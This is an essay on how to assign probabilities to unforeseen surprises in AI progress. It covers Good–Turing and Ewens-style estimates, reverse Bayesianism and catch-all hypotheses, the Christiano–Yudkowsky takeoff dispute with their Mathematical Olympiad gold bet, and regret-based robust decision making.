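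In 1978 the mathematician John Kingman proved that someone with such beliefs must think as if some kinds of event recur with fixed frequencies, possibly alongside a fixed share of one-off events. She may be uncertain about all these numbers. If the observations go on forever, a new kind will therefore either never appear again or appear infinitely often.

Under the Ewens rule there are no permanent one-offs, and the chance of novelty falls towards zero. But Kingman's theorem also allows beliefs under which, say, one observation in ten will be of a new kind, however many observations have come before. The symmetry assumption is therefore consistent both with the claim that AI will never run out of new kinds of surprise and with the claim that it will, so people who disagree about this have to settle it with evidence.

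### Fifty surprises in a log

The simplest estimate doesn't need θ at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster has logged 50 surprises in AI over five years and sorted them into kinds. Twelve of them are of a kind that appears only once in the log. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

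12 / 50 = 24%

She can use the kinds she has seen only once to estimate the chance that the next entry will be of a new kind. That entry will be the 51st in the log, and it will be of a new kind exactly when it is a one-off, meaning that no other entry in the log is of its kind. If order makes no difference, each of the 51 entries is equally likely to be the last, so the chance that the last one is new is the expected number of one-offs divided by 51. She doesn't know that number yet, but 12 of her 50 entries so far are one-offs, so 24% is a reasonable estimate.

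According to Zabell, Alan Turing seems to have been the first to see how informative such counts are, while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. His statistical assistant, I. J. Good, later published on the subject. Researchers have since used these methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, including those he never wrote down, and to test whether he wrote a newly discovered poem.

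The estimate is a partial answer to Popper. The forecaster logs about ten surprises a year. If each one still has about a 24% chance of being a new kind, the chance of at least one new kind next year is 1 − 0.76^10, or about 94%. She can't describe such a surprise in advance, but a colleague can check next December whether one occurred.

This estimate is rough, however. Suppose that, besides the 12 kinds seen once, she has seen 7 kinds twice and 6 kinds four times, for a total of 25 kinds and 50 entries. The standard error is then about ten percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 15% or 35%.

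Other rules give different answers for the same log. De Morgan's rule, for someone who started without a list, gives 1/51, or about 2%, and would give the same answer even if all 50 surprises had been of different kinds. The Ewens rule does much better if she chooses θ to fit the log. With a θ of about 19, she would have expected 25 kinds in 50 observations, and the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 28%.

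Statisticians often use a version with a second parameter, α (alpha), between 0 and 1. After n observations of k kinds, the chance of a new kind is

(θ + αk) / (θ + n)

so each new kind she finds makes further new kinds more likely than they would otherwise have been. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log gives about 26%, nearly the same as the Ewens rule. But the two rules come apart later. By the time she has logged 500 surprises, the Ewens rule gives a new kind a chance of 3.7%, while the two-parameter rule leads her to expect one of about 8.5%. Fifty entries can't tell her much about which is right. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for "species-sampling" problems*, prove that when the two-parameter model is correct, a statistician with enough data can pin down α, but no amount of data will pin down θ.

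### Betting on something nobody has described

The species rules cover repeated observations of roughly the same sort. Economists have asked more generally how a person's credences should change when she thinks of a new possibility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that her relative credences in the old possibilities should stay the same. Suppose a researcher gives 60% to one explanation of a result and 40% to another. A colleague then suggests a third, and she gives it 20%. Her credences in the old explanations should fall to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. If she later rules out the new explanation, ordinary updating takes her back to 60% and 40%, which is why the process is a sort of Bayesian updating in reverse.

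Their assumptions are about choices rather than credences. The main one is that learning of a new possibility doesn't change how the researcher ranks bets that concern only the old ones. They prove that, given the usual axioms of expected utility, this is equivalent to keeping the ratios between her credences in the old possibilities. So anyone who rejects keeping the ratios must also reject at least one of the assumptions about choice. But the theory doesn't determine whether she should give the new explanation 20% or 2%.

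The person in this model always acts as if her current list were complete, however many times she has had to extend it. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, corrected this by adding an outcome called "none of the above". In their example, two medicines may each succeed or fail, which gives four possible combinations. If each medicine might also have an effect that nobody has imagined, there are nine combinations, and five of them include something she can't describe.

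She can still bet on whether an unlisted side effect will appear, since everyone will be able to tell afterwards. Karni and Vierø exclude bets whose prize is an unknown side effect, because nobody could deliver the prize if no such effect turned up. Suppose a bet pays $100 if both medicines do only what is on her list, and she finds it exactly as attractive as a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of $100. Then she gives a 10% probability to something unlisted. An observer may even detect such a credence without asking her. If she bets that the new medicine is more likely to work than the old one, yet takes the old one herself, she is probably worried about something that isn't on the list.

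When she does discover a new effect, the theory again keeps the ratios among the outcomes she could already describe, but the probability of "none of the above" can rise or fall. Karni and Vierø point out that explorers who found an unknown region of the Earth had fewer left to find, whereas scientists who discovered the structure of DNA learned that they had been more ignorant than they thought. An AI forecaster who has just been surprised must therefore decide which case hers resembles. If she thinks a new capability has opened up a whole field, she can coherently become more confident of further surprises.

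Neither of these models shows how to get from past surprises to a probability. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, connects them with the species rules. He imagines someone who draws one object after another and initially can't conceive of any of them. Without the concept of red, she can't bet that the third object will be red, but she can bet that it will be the same as the second and different from the first.

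Schipper assumes that she maximises expected utility, regards patterns with the same numbers of repeats as equally good bets, and rules out no pattern. He also assumes that her willingness to bet on a known object depends only on how often it has come up and how many draws there have been, and that her willingness to bet on a new one depends only on the number of draws and how many different objects have come up. He proves that she meets these conditions if and only if her credences follow the two-parameter rule. If her willingness to bet on a new object depends only on the number of draws, her credences follow the Ewens rule.

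So other people can find out her θ by offering her a bet. Suppose she follows the Ewens rule and is indifferent to risk. After one draw, she would pay at most $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the second object is different from the first. Her probability of a new object is therefore 75%, which means that θ/(θ + 1) is 0.75 and θ is 3. The rule then commits her to a probability of 3/13, or about 23%, after ten draws. If she says 60% at that point, she has to change one of her two probabilities or abandon the rule, even though nobody has named any object that she might draw.

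Schipper also proves that the De Morgan, Ewens and two-parameter rules all keep the ratios that reverse Bayesianism requires. The symmetry assumption alone doesn't guarantee this. None of these theorems shows that a forecaster ought to make the assumptions, and there are good reasons to hesitate to make them about AI.

### When the forest changes

The symmetry assumption is plausible when an observer walks through one forest. Schipper says it may be justified for research if new projects are organised and funded by the same procedure each year. AI research doesn't look much like that, because the money, the methods and the number of people change from year to year, and one discovery can create new lines of work.

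The forecaster can at least check her log for this. If order makes no difference, the 12 one-off entries should be scattered evenly through it, with about five among the last 20 entries. The chance of nine or more there is only about 0.6%. If she finds nine, she should drop the 24% estimate. At least nine of her last 20 surprises were of a new kind when they arrived, so something like 45% would be a better guess until she knows more.

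A rule that Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 is closer to this way of thinking. It treats "new or not new" rather like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and estimates the chance of novelty from the share of past observations that were new at the time. In the forecaster's log, 25 of the 50 observations were new, so the rule gives a 50% chance that the next one will be. The rule violates the symmetry assumption and doesn't keep the ratios between known kinds. Schipper suggests that Kuipers may not have been thinking of repeated sampling in similar circumstances. If circumstances aren't similar, lacking these properties is hardly a fault. But then the forecaster has to say how circumstances are changing, and she may know as little about that as she does about the surprises.

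I think a more troublesome problem is that nobody has an accepted test for whether two surprises are of the same kind, whereas biologists can mostly agree on whether two animals belong to the same species. Unexpectedly good results in mathematics and in programming could count as two kinds of surprise, or as one kind that happened twice. If the forecaster sorts so finely that every entry is unique, the Good–Turing estimate is 100%, but it falls to zero if she sorts coarsely enough.

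She can partly deal with this by writing down how the entries will be sorted before she looks at the log, and having someone else sort them. The estimate is then a good forecast of how that person will classify the next entry. As a claim about AI, it still depends on how the entries were sorted, so she should explain the method whenever she quotes it.

### The catch-all hypothesis

A forecaster may also worry that her theory of AI progress is wrong and that nobody has proposed the right one. She can add a catch-all hypothesis, that some theory not on her list is true, and give it a probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this approach in 1970 and was wary of giving the catch-all a definite number. It makes updating on new evidence difficult, because Bayes's rule requires her to know how probable each hypothesis, including the catch-all, made that evidence.

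Suppose she gives 50% to theory A, 40% to theory B and 10% to the catch-all. Then something happens that had a 1% chance if A is true and a 2% chance if B is true. To update, she also needs to say how likely it was if the truth is something she has never thought of. An answer of 1% would lower the catch-all to about 7%, while 50% would raise it to about 79%. She has no theory from which to work out the answer, so her new credence in the catch-all depends on an arbitrary choice.

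She can still compare A with B. Whatever she says about the catch-all, the evidence changes the ratio of their probabilities from 5:4 to 5:8. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended that scientists compare their existing theories in this way and leave out the catch-all. That is sensible advice for choosing between A and B, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how likely it is that both are wrong, which is what she wanted to know.

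John Earman raised a further difficulty in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). A new theory's probability would naturally come out of the catch-all's share, which then shrinks with each new theory. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, it is down to about 0.3% after five. The sixth would have to start with almost nothing, however good it was, and the repeated discoveries would have made the forecaster nearly certain that nothing was left to discover. Karni and Vierø avoid this result by letting the probability of "none of the above" grow after a discovery, but the forecaster has to decide by how much.

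These objections are weaker against the species rules. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a new kind of surprise doesn't need to know what an unknown theory would predict, because the symmetry assumption gives her a probability for "new" and "not new" at every step, and each entry tests those probabilities. But because she has assumed the symmetry, she hasn't allowed for the process working in a way she hasn't thought of.

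Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a reason to take the catch-all seriously. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of, when a theory nobody had yet conceived fitted the same evidence just as well. Stanford draws on nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. Since this has happened so often, he argues, scientists are probably missing serious alternatives now.

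Stanford's argument is an induction from past surprises, much like the forecaster's log, and it supports a large catch-all in fundamental science, although people sometimes cite it as if it showed that such probabilities are hopeless. The right size for the catch-all is less clear, because it depends on whether scientists today resemble those in his examples. His critics reply that there are now many more scientists, that they explore more alternatives, and that a theory that has survived this scrutiny deserves more trust than Darwin's theory of heredity did. This reply is harder to make about AI forecasting, where most of the theories are a few years old.

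### A surprise party

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who published a paper and a short book on reasoning with unknown possibilities in 2021, accept that people can reason about their own limited awareness, but they reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you. You should now think an affair less likely relative to mere friendship, because the party would explain what you saw if they are only friends. Thinking of a new possibility has therefore changed the ratio between the probabilities of two old ones.

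A defender of the rule can reply that you described the old possibilities too coarsely. You had been comparing an affair with a friendship in which she was visiting for some reason you had thought of, and the ratio between those two needn't change. The party adds another possibility in which they are just friends. This reply seems right to me, but it means that you can apply the rule safely only if you have divided the old possibilities finely enough, and you may not know whether you have until you think of the new one. Schipper also allows that the ratios may reasonably change when a discovery upsets your understanding of what you already knew.

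AI forecasters could easily be in this position. Someone comparing fast and slow progress might learn of a training method she had never considered. If the method helps explain recent results without any further speed-up, she should change the odds between fast and slow progress rather than scale both probabilities down by the same factor.

Steele and Stefánsson also point out that people apparently learn in which situations to expect growth in awareness, even though it takes them by surprise. Someone who has played chess for twenty years doesn't expect to meet a new kind of piece, but in her first week at an AI company she should expect to hear of several things she has never imagined. I think this is the best reason for giving unimagined events a probability, even a rough one. A person who refuses to do so either treats these two situations alike or treats them differently without saying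 by how much.

### How much the new thing matters

A 24% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind doesn't measure how important that surprise would be. It could be anything from an odd habit in a chatbot's prose to the collapse of the banking system. Karni and Vierø represent a person's attitude to the unknown by a single utility for "none of the above", which is high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her. One could infer this utility from her choices, but it measures her feelings about unknown consequences and isn't evidence of what they will be.

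She could try to use the same argument to estimate the size of new surprises from her log. If the order of the entries makes no difference, the average cost per entry of new kinds of surprise should be roughly the total cost of the 12 one-off entries divided by 50. If each of the 12 cost $1 million, the estimate is $240,000 per entry. If eleven cost $1 million and the twelfth cost $1 billion, it is about $20 million. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether one rare disaster happened to occur during the five years she kept the log.

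The worst cases can't appear in a log. Schipper mentions an urn that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2019 to describe human creativity. A black ball in Bostrom's urn is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, whereas in Schipper's it means only that the next object is new. Nobody can estimate how common Bostrom's black balls are from past draws, because nobody would be left to count them.

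## The dispute over whether expecting surprise must produce specific predictions

A log of surprises takes years to fill, and a forecaster's colleagues may want to know sooner whether expecting surprise commits her to any claim they would deny. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in November 2021, in comment threads and in chat sessions that they later published. They already disagreed about how suddenly AI will transform the world. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) presents Christiano's side as the claim that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If so, people will live through several years of startling change before the most extreme change arrives. Yudkowsky expected life to go on more or less as usual until a sudden end.

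Neither man was certain, and Christiano put the chance of a sudden transition at about one in three. Their forecasts for the next few years were hard to tell apart, since both would extend a trend line for as long as they had one. But Yudkowsky said that AI kept surprising people who believed in gradual progress, and Christiano wanted to know what Yudkowsky would have predicted instead.

### Yudkowsky's case for admitting ignorance

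Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly unpredictable, and he claimed no general ability to tell whether a trend would continue or break. When people assured him that the final run-up to world-ending AI definitely couldn't start in 2022, he answered that it wouldn't surprise him if it did. He called this sort of answer an antiprediction. It sounds bold, but the speaker is only denying someone else's confident claim and admitting that he doesn't know.

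Alexander didn't find smooth graphs reassuring, because people can choose the graph afterwards. He imagined an AI whose intelligence triples every year. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. People who later work out what to measure will find steady growth throughout, but nobody had that graph at the time.

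Sometimes a person does extrapolate a trend in advance and nobody believes the prediction. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. His prediction now looks conservative, but according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), listeners took it for a joke because he had only two data points.

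Yudkowsky was also suspicious of people who say that something won't happen within five or ten years. They are right in most years simply because the event can arrive only once. He once asked a gathering of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that definitely couldn't be done within two years. They fell silent until one named Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. By Yudkowsky's account, that answer was only just right, because programs solved them the year after the two years ended. He doubted that anybody could reliably rule things out much further ahead.

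Yudkowsky concluded that people who see more order in the world should do the forecasting. If Christiano thought the next five years were fairly predictable, he could write down what he expected and get credit if he was right, whether or not anyone bet against him. Yudkowsky's example was Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had said in advance that making language models bigger would keep working. Yudkowsky thought someone who said only afterwards that GPT-3 was no surprise deserved much less credit.

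### Christiano's case for putting numbers on it

Christiano replied that anyone who expects more breaks than he does must give individual trends a higher chance of breaking. He could therefore name any trend he expected to stay smooth, and he and Yudkowsky would immediately disagree about it. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break, and he offered to bet on almost anything, preferably something related to AI.

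Christiano also complained about the phrase "would not surprise me", because someone who uses it can't be shown wrong whether or not the event happens. He kept offering rough guesses that could prove wrong, so he was bound to look worse in retrospect. He said he didn't want credit for its own sake. If Yudkowsky's view was right, he wanted some sign that would make him take it more seriously, and if it was wrong, he wanted Yudkowsky to find out. Neither could happen if the view made no near-term predictions. He added that if the two really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say afterward that the world had turned out as he said.

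Yudkowsky advised Christiano to simply publish his own forecasts. Christiano said that they all felt boring to him, and that he knew how to compare two forecasters but not how to judge one alone. If he listed 20 strange events that he doubted would happen and 2 of them did, he couldn't tell whether to take Yudkowsky more seriously without Yudkowsky's numbers for the same events. This objection is fair because a forecaster's score depends on how hard the questions were. But a third person or a betting market could supply numbers for comparison, so publishing would still have been of some use, though it wouldn't have tested Yudkowsky.

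An antiprediction commits the speaker to something once she attaches a probability to it. Suppose a critic gives an event a 0.1% chance of happening this year and she gives it 5%. If it happens, the odds between their views shift 50 to 1 in her favour. If it doesn't, they shift only 1.05 to 1 against her, so her view can survive many years without the event. But if she gives the same 5% every January for ten years, she is giving the event a 40% chance of happening within the decade. If she does this for many separate breakthroughs, the small chances add up to a prediction, as they did for the forecaster with 20 trends.

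Christiano's inference holds only for surprises that break a named trend. In Alexander's example, society changes even though the true growth rate never does. Yudkowsky thought serious trouble would most likely start with an innovation that turned some step from impossible into merely expensive, and such a change might hardly show on existing graphs. Someone who expects surprises of this kind can agree with Christiano about every benchmark, but she should still give a probability that something important will happen that the benchmarks don't cover, and explain how to recognise it afterwards.

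### Learning Atari in two hours

In early November 2021 Yudkowsky pointed to a program called EfficientZero, which had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero, an earlier program from DeepMind, had trained on 200 million frames. In the transcript that he and Christiano published, Yudkowsky suggests that this result, if true, falsifies Christiano's view that progress in busy areas of AI is gradual.

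By frame count, EfficientZero seemed up to 2,000 times more efficient than MuZero, but MuZero had apparently used its extra frames to play better. The writer Gwern estimated that a version of MuZero built to use fewer frames would have needed only about four times as many as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so another factor of four was unremarkable. Holden Karnofsky, who was following the conversation, asked why the discussion hadn't ended there. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, since a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software.

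Christiano later listed three points in his favor. The gain was probably much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, so outsiders hadn't really overtaken it. DeepMind also seemed not to have cared much about this measure, which would explain why nobody there had tried to improve it sooner. Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point", meaning credit for having given a higher probability to what happened. He blamed himself partly for taking exciting news at face value.

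Yudkowsky added that even jerky progress has to look slow almost all the time, so people should judge it over many events. If he was right, Christiano would gain a little credit in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yudkowsky gave a startling jump a 1% chance each week and Christiano gave it 0.25%. Two years without a jump would favour Christiano by about 2.2 to 1. A single jump in those two years would instead favour Yudkowsky by about 1.8 to 1, so both could go on for years feeling that events supported their view.

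During the argument, Christiano had made the related point that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much credit by citing isolated events to which Christiano gave a 10% probability. Yudkowsky had to give such events a higher probability than that, and he would then lose credit each time nothing of the kind happened.

### What twenty trends can show

Christiano suggested a test of this sort. Yudkowsky would give each of five odd events a 20% chance, Christiano would give each 5%, and they would see what happened. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two views shift by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. If the five events are independent and none occurs, the ratio is

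(0.95 / 0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4

in favour of the 5% view. An onlooker who had thought the two views equally likely to be right would now give the 20% view about 30%. That is a real shift, but a modest one.

With 20 trends the result can be much clearer, or it can be no help at all:

| Trends that break, out of 20 | Shift in the odds | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 to 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 5% |
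| 2 | 1.4 to 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 20% |

Each break multiplies the odds by four in favour of the 20% view over the 5% view, and each trend that holds multiplies them by about 1.19 the other way, so it takes about eight trends that hold to cancel one break. The two effects balance when about 11% of trends break, so two breaks out of 20 barely move the odds. Neither view has done well in that case, because the 20% view implies four breaks and the 5% view implies one. Someone who had said 10% would have done slightly better than either.

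The two sides only have to agree on a list of trends, state what share they expect to break, and wait. Neither has to say which ones will break. If the 5% view is right, it would typically take about 50 independent trends to shift the odds in its favor by a factor of 100. If the 20% view is right, it would take about 33.

### Who picks the trends

The calculation assumes somebody drew up the list before seeing the results, but people who argue about AI usually cite whatever has just surprised them. Suppose 100 independent trends each have a 5% chance of breaking, and exactly five break. If someone cites only those five, the evidence seems to favour the 20% view by 4⁵, or about 1,000 to 1. The full record favours the 5% view by about 12,000 to 1.

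Choosing the trends in advance can also distort the result. If the person who expects breaks picks the trends he thinks most fragile, a high rate of breaks shows that he can spot fragile trends, but is weak evidence about trends in general. Christiano worried about letting Yudkowsky pick arbitrary subjects, because knowledge of the subject would then matter more than their difference in outlook. They also disagreed about which subjects mattered. Christiano wanted to talk about investment and profits, which Yudkowsky thought had little to do with how AI would become dangerous. Yudkowsky preferred machine translation and romantic chatbots.

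When they did discuss translation, they struggled to find a disagreement. Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to her almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano's middle guess was that she would get real-time text about as good as an above-average bilingual typist could produce. Yudkowsky replied that he expected a competitive market with little profit, and that he thought Christiano predicted the same.

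A fair procedure would be for a neutral person to draw trends at random from a large published collection. Both sides could then state a separate probability for each trend, since some trends may be more fragile than others.

### What counts as a break

Whether EfficientZero counts as a break from the earlier trend depends on how a break is defined. Its average score was 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best for the same amount of play. The older method would have needed about four times as many frames to match it. Christiano looked at the 27 games separately and found that progress on eight of them was large and more than 50% faster than the earlier trend. Someone counting games would therefore have recorded eight breaks, but might have recorded none by tracking the number of frames needed.

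Christiano's own theory raised a similar problem. He expected smooth progress where many people were working hard and allowed for jumps in neglected areas. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano could then excuse every jump by saying that nobody had been trying. A commenter on the transcript made the objection more precise by pointing out that in the Wright brothers' time, heavier-than-air flight was a neglected field, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Whether the aeroplane counts against the theory therefore depends on how the field is defined. Christiano answered that jumps become steadily less likely as more people work towards a particular measure, and that he would bet accordingly. The theory is usable only if he says how crowded a field is before the result is known, which he offered to do.

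### When trends break together

The eight Atari games also aren't eight independent pieces of evidence, since one program produced all the results. If five trends can break only together, five that hold count as one observation, and the odds shift by 1.2 to 1 instead of 2.4 to 1. Counting linked trends separately causes a far larger error when they break. If one discovery broke all 20 trends in the earlier example, someone who made this mistake would multiply 20 fours together and get odds of a trillion to one instead of 4 to 1.

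Yudkowsky expected a few underlying discoveries to have wide effects, so someone who agrees with him should state a probability for the shared cause as well as for each trend. If the trends share a cause, adding more of them won't help much, and the two sides have to collect evidence over more years instead.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The argument eventually produced one sharp disagreement. Yudkowsky suspected that programs for proving theorems needed a good idea, not just more money. He wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal for an AI at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of this at about 1% and asked Yudkowsky for his own number, adding that if it was only 2%, they should talk about something else.

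Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would have the necessary ability by the end of 2025. So the probability of the event he said would not surprise him at all might have been as low as that, even with an extra year. Readers could not tell from his words alone whether he meant 16% or 60%.

Christiano first put the probability of an AI winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. He then looked through ten past Olympiads, which seemed easier for a machine than he had expected. He thought gold was unlikely on four of the papers, tough but possible on another four, and imaginable on two. A system with several attempts might well get an easy paper, so he raised his estimate to 8%. He put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem on any paper, which by his rule was usually problem six, at only 4%.

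Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) required an AI built before the contest to win gold at an Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky had already set aside the requirement, in an existing challenge to AI developers, that the program be open-source, because it concerned companies rather than ability. The two bet for credit rather than money. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his probability if he wanted more credit for a win, and later treated it as exactly 16%.

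Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so a gold would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If there were no gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 0.13 bits in Christiano's favour.

The trader who set up a Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, said it would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a success. Traders still argued about what counted as one. One thought a new model could qualify by doing well on the 2024 paper if it had never seen the questions. Christiano said early in 2025 that by then he would judge only by the coming Olympiad.

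DeepMind's silver-medal result of July 2024 had already shown how the outcome of a bet could depend on a definition. In the discussion *AI achieves silver medal standard solving international*, a commenter asked how a similar bet on silver would have resolved. The system had exceeded the time limits, and the commenter thought that people had given it the answers to some problems, so that it only had to prove them. The commenter later marked the objection as probably retracted, but was still confused about what had happened.

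The July 2025 results were clearer. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. According to the company's description in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists marked the proofs, not the Olympiad's own graders. But Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification.

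Christiano seems to have accepted the result. A commenter on his post reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Christiano's acknowledgement was enough under the market's rule, so no statement from Yudkowsky was needed.

### How much one bit is worth

Yudkowsky won the comparison, but the result surprised both men, with a surprisal of 2.6 bits for him and 3.6 for Christiano. A commenter who had posted 30% in 2022, citing only intuition, did better than either, and so did the traders, who were then trading at prices between 40% and 58%. Alex Wei, a member of the OpenAI team responsible, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely" when he joined the company.

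Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would also take the loss as general evidence that his margins of error were too narrow. If no AI had won gold, he should have lowered the 2040 probability by about 1.3 points, by the rule that expected changes of mind must balance.

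Christiano was more cautious about what the bet showed about the main dispute. The bet tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Investment in theorem-proving had been low, so a jump there would be little evidence about crowded areas, and he had almost no trend to extrapolate. He had first written that if Yudkowsky won, somebody who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. A commenter called this far too strong for two people who had each spent little effort on the question, and suggested something like 1.05 times. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote.

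The doubling is correct if an onlooker judges the two men only by these two numbers. But onlookers wanted to know whose general picture of AI was better, and two hurried guesses are weak evidence of that.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a separate reason for caution. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the systems solved were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and DeepMind's specialised system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The new systems therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability. Epoch AI credits them with greater reliability, because they had one attempt at each problem and produced five proofs without a logical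 gap.

That gain may have been larger than it sounds. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) cites evaluations in which leading models failed to reach bronze on the same exam. Epoch AI also looked at such tests and was more impressed, because the best public model solved one medium problem and came close on two others.

Yudkowsky's win still counts even though the paper was easy, because Christiano had raised his estimate to 8% to allow for an easy paper. The easy paper does explain how Christiano could lose on gold while his more confident prediction held in 2025, when no AI system solved problem six, the hardest that year. Yudkowsky gave him no credit for this, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it.

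The gold medal may not have been a break in a trend. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) says that no AI system could earn any points at the Olympiad in 2023. DeepMind's systems then scored 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Most of the gain therefore came a year before the gold medal, and Christiano had specifically said he would give Yudkowsky no credit for a result at that level. Manifold's traders had moved from about 69% after the silver medal to above 80% early in 2025, and to 93% when OpenAI announced its result. Anyone who followed the market would have largely expected the gold medal before July.

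The bet was a weak test because each man, by his own probabilities, could expect it to yield only 0.04 or 0.05 bits of evidence in his favour. They would have needed 20 to 25 independent bets like it to expect a single bit. They looked for other bets, and Yudkowsky named three things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a world economy that doubles within four years, and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, or a training run of that size before the dangers of AI reached a critical point. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth before 2045, but he recognized that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before then unless the world was ending.

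## The case for preparing instead of assigning probabilities

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length and agreed on one bet. An observer might conclude that the exercise was a mistake. If AI is going to surprise everybody, governments and businesses may do better to prepare for surprises than to estimate their probabilities.

Bruce Pease, who spent 30 years in American intelligence, comes close to this view in an essay for The Cipher Brief. He separates warning, which deals with vulnerabilities and possibilities, from forecasting, which deals with likelihoods and is much harder. One of the few things he is willing to forecast about AI is that it will surprise people repeatedly. He thinks this will happen because people will struggle to tell the likely developments from the merely possible ones, not because they lack imagination.

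### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

The best-known source for this view is the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In Knight's example, a champagne maker can't say which of his bottles will burst, but about the same share bursts every year, so he treats the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this risk. He reserved "uncertainty" for cases so unlike any others that nobody can work out a frequency, such as a manufacturer's decision to enlarge his factory. Nobody will insure the manufacturer against being wrong, and Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing that uncertainty.

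In a 1937 article, John Maynard Keynes gave more examples, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites him among those who doubt that unique events can be assigned probabilities.

Neither Knight nor Keynes thought people should stop judging what was likely. Knight's manufacturer makes the best estimate he can and then judges how far to trust it. Keynes observed that people have to act anyway, so they fall back on conventions. One is to assume that present conditions will last, which is a poor convention for somebody who expects surprises.

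The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that one can measure a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she would bet. She could name odds on the price of copper, but Knight and Keynes would have asked why anybody should rely on those odds.

### Choosing a plan without probabilities

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a method for such cases, now called robust decision making. It starts with the plans, whereas planners usually agree on a forecast first and then pick a plan that suits it. Analysts run each plan through a computer model many times under different assumptions, without weighting the results by probability. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, change the plan to cope better, and run it again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method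 to plan for a changing climate.

A small example shows how one can choose without probabilities. Suppose a hospital group is deciding how to use AI. Under plan A it hands its scheduling and records to one supplier's system and lets the old staff go. Under plan B it buys a smaller system and keeps enough trained people to manage without it. The payoffs are invented:

| | System works as promised | Price rises sharply | Supplier withdraws it |
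|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A pays | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan B pays | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Regret from A | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Regret from B | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan would have done. The largest regret is 5 for plan A and 3 for plan B. A hospital that wants to minimize its largest regret will choose B, without having to estimate how likely any of the futures is.

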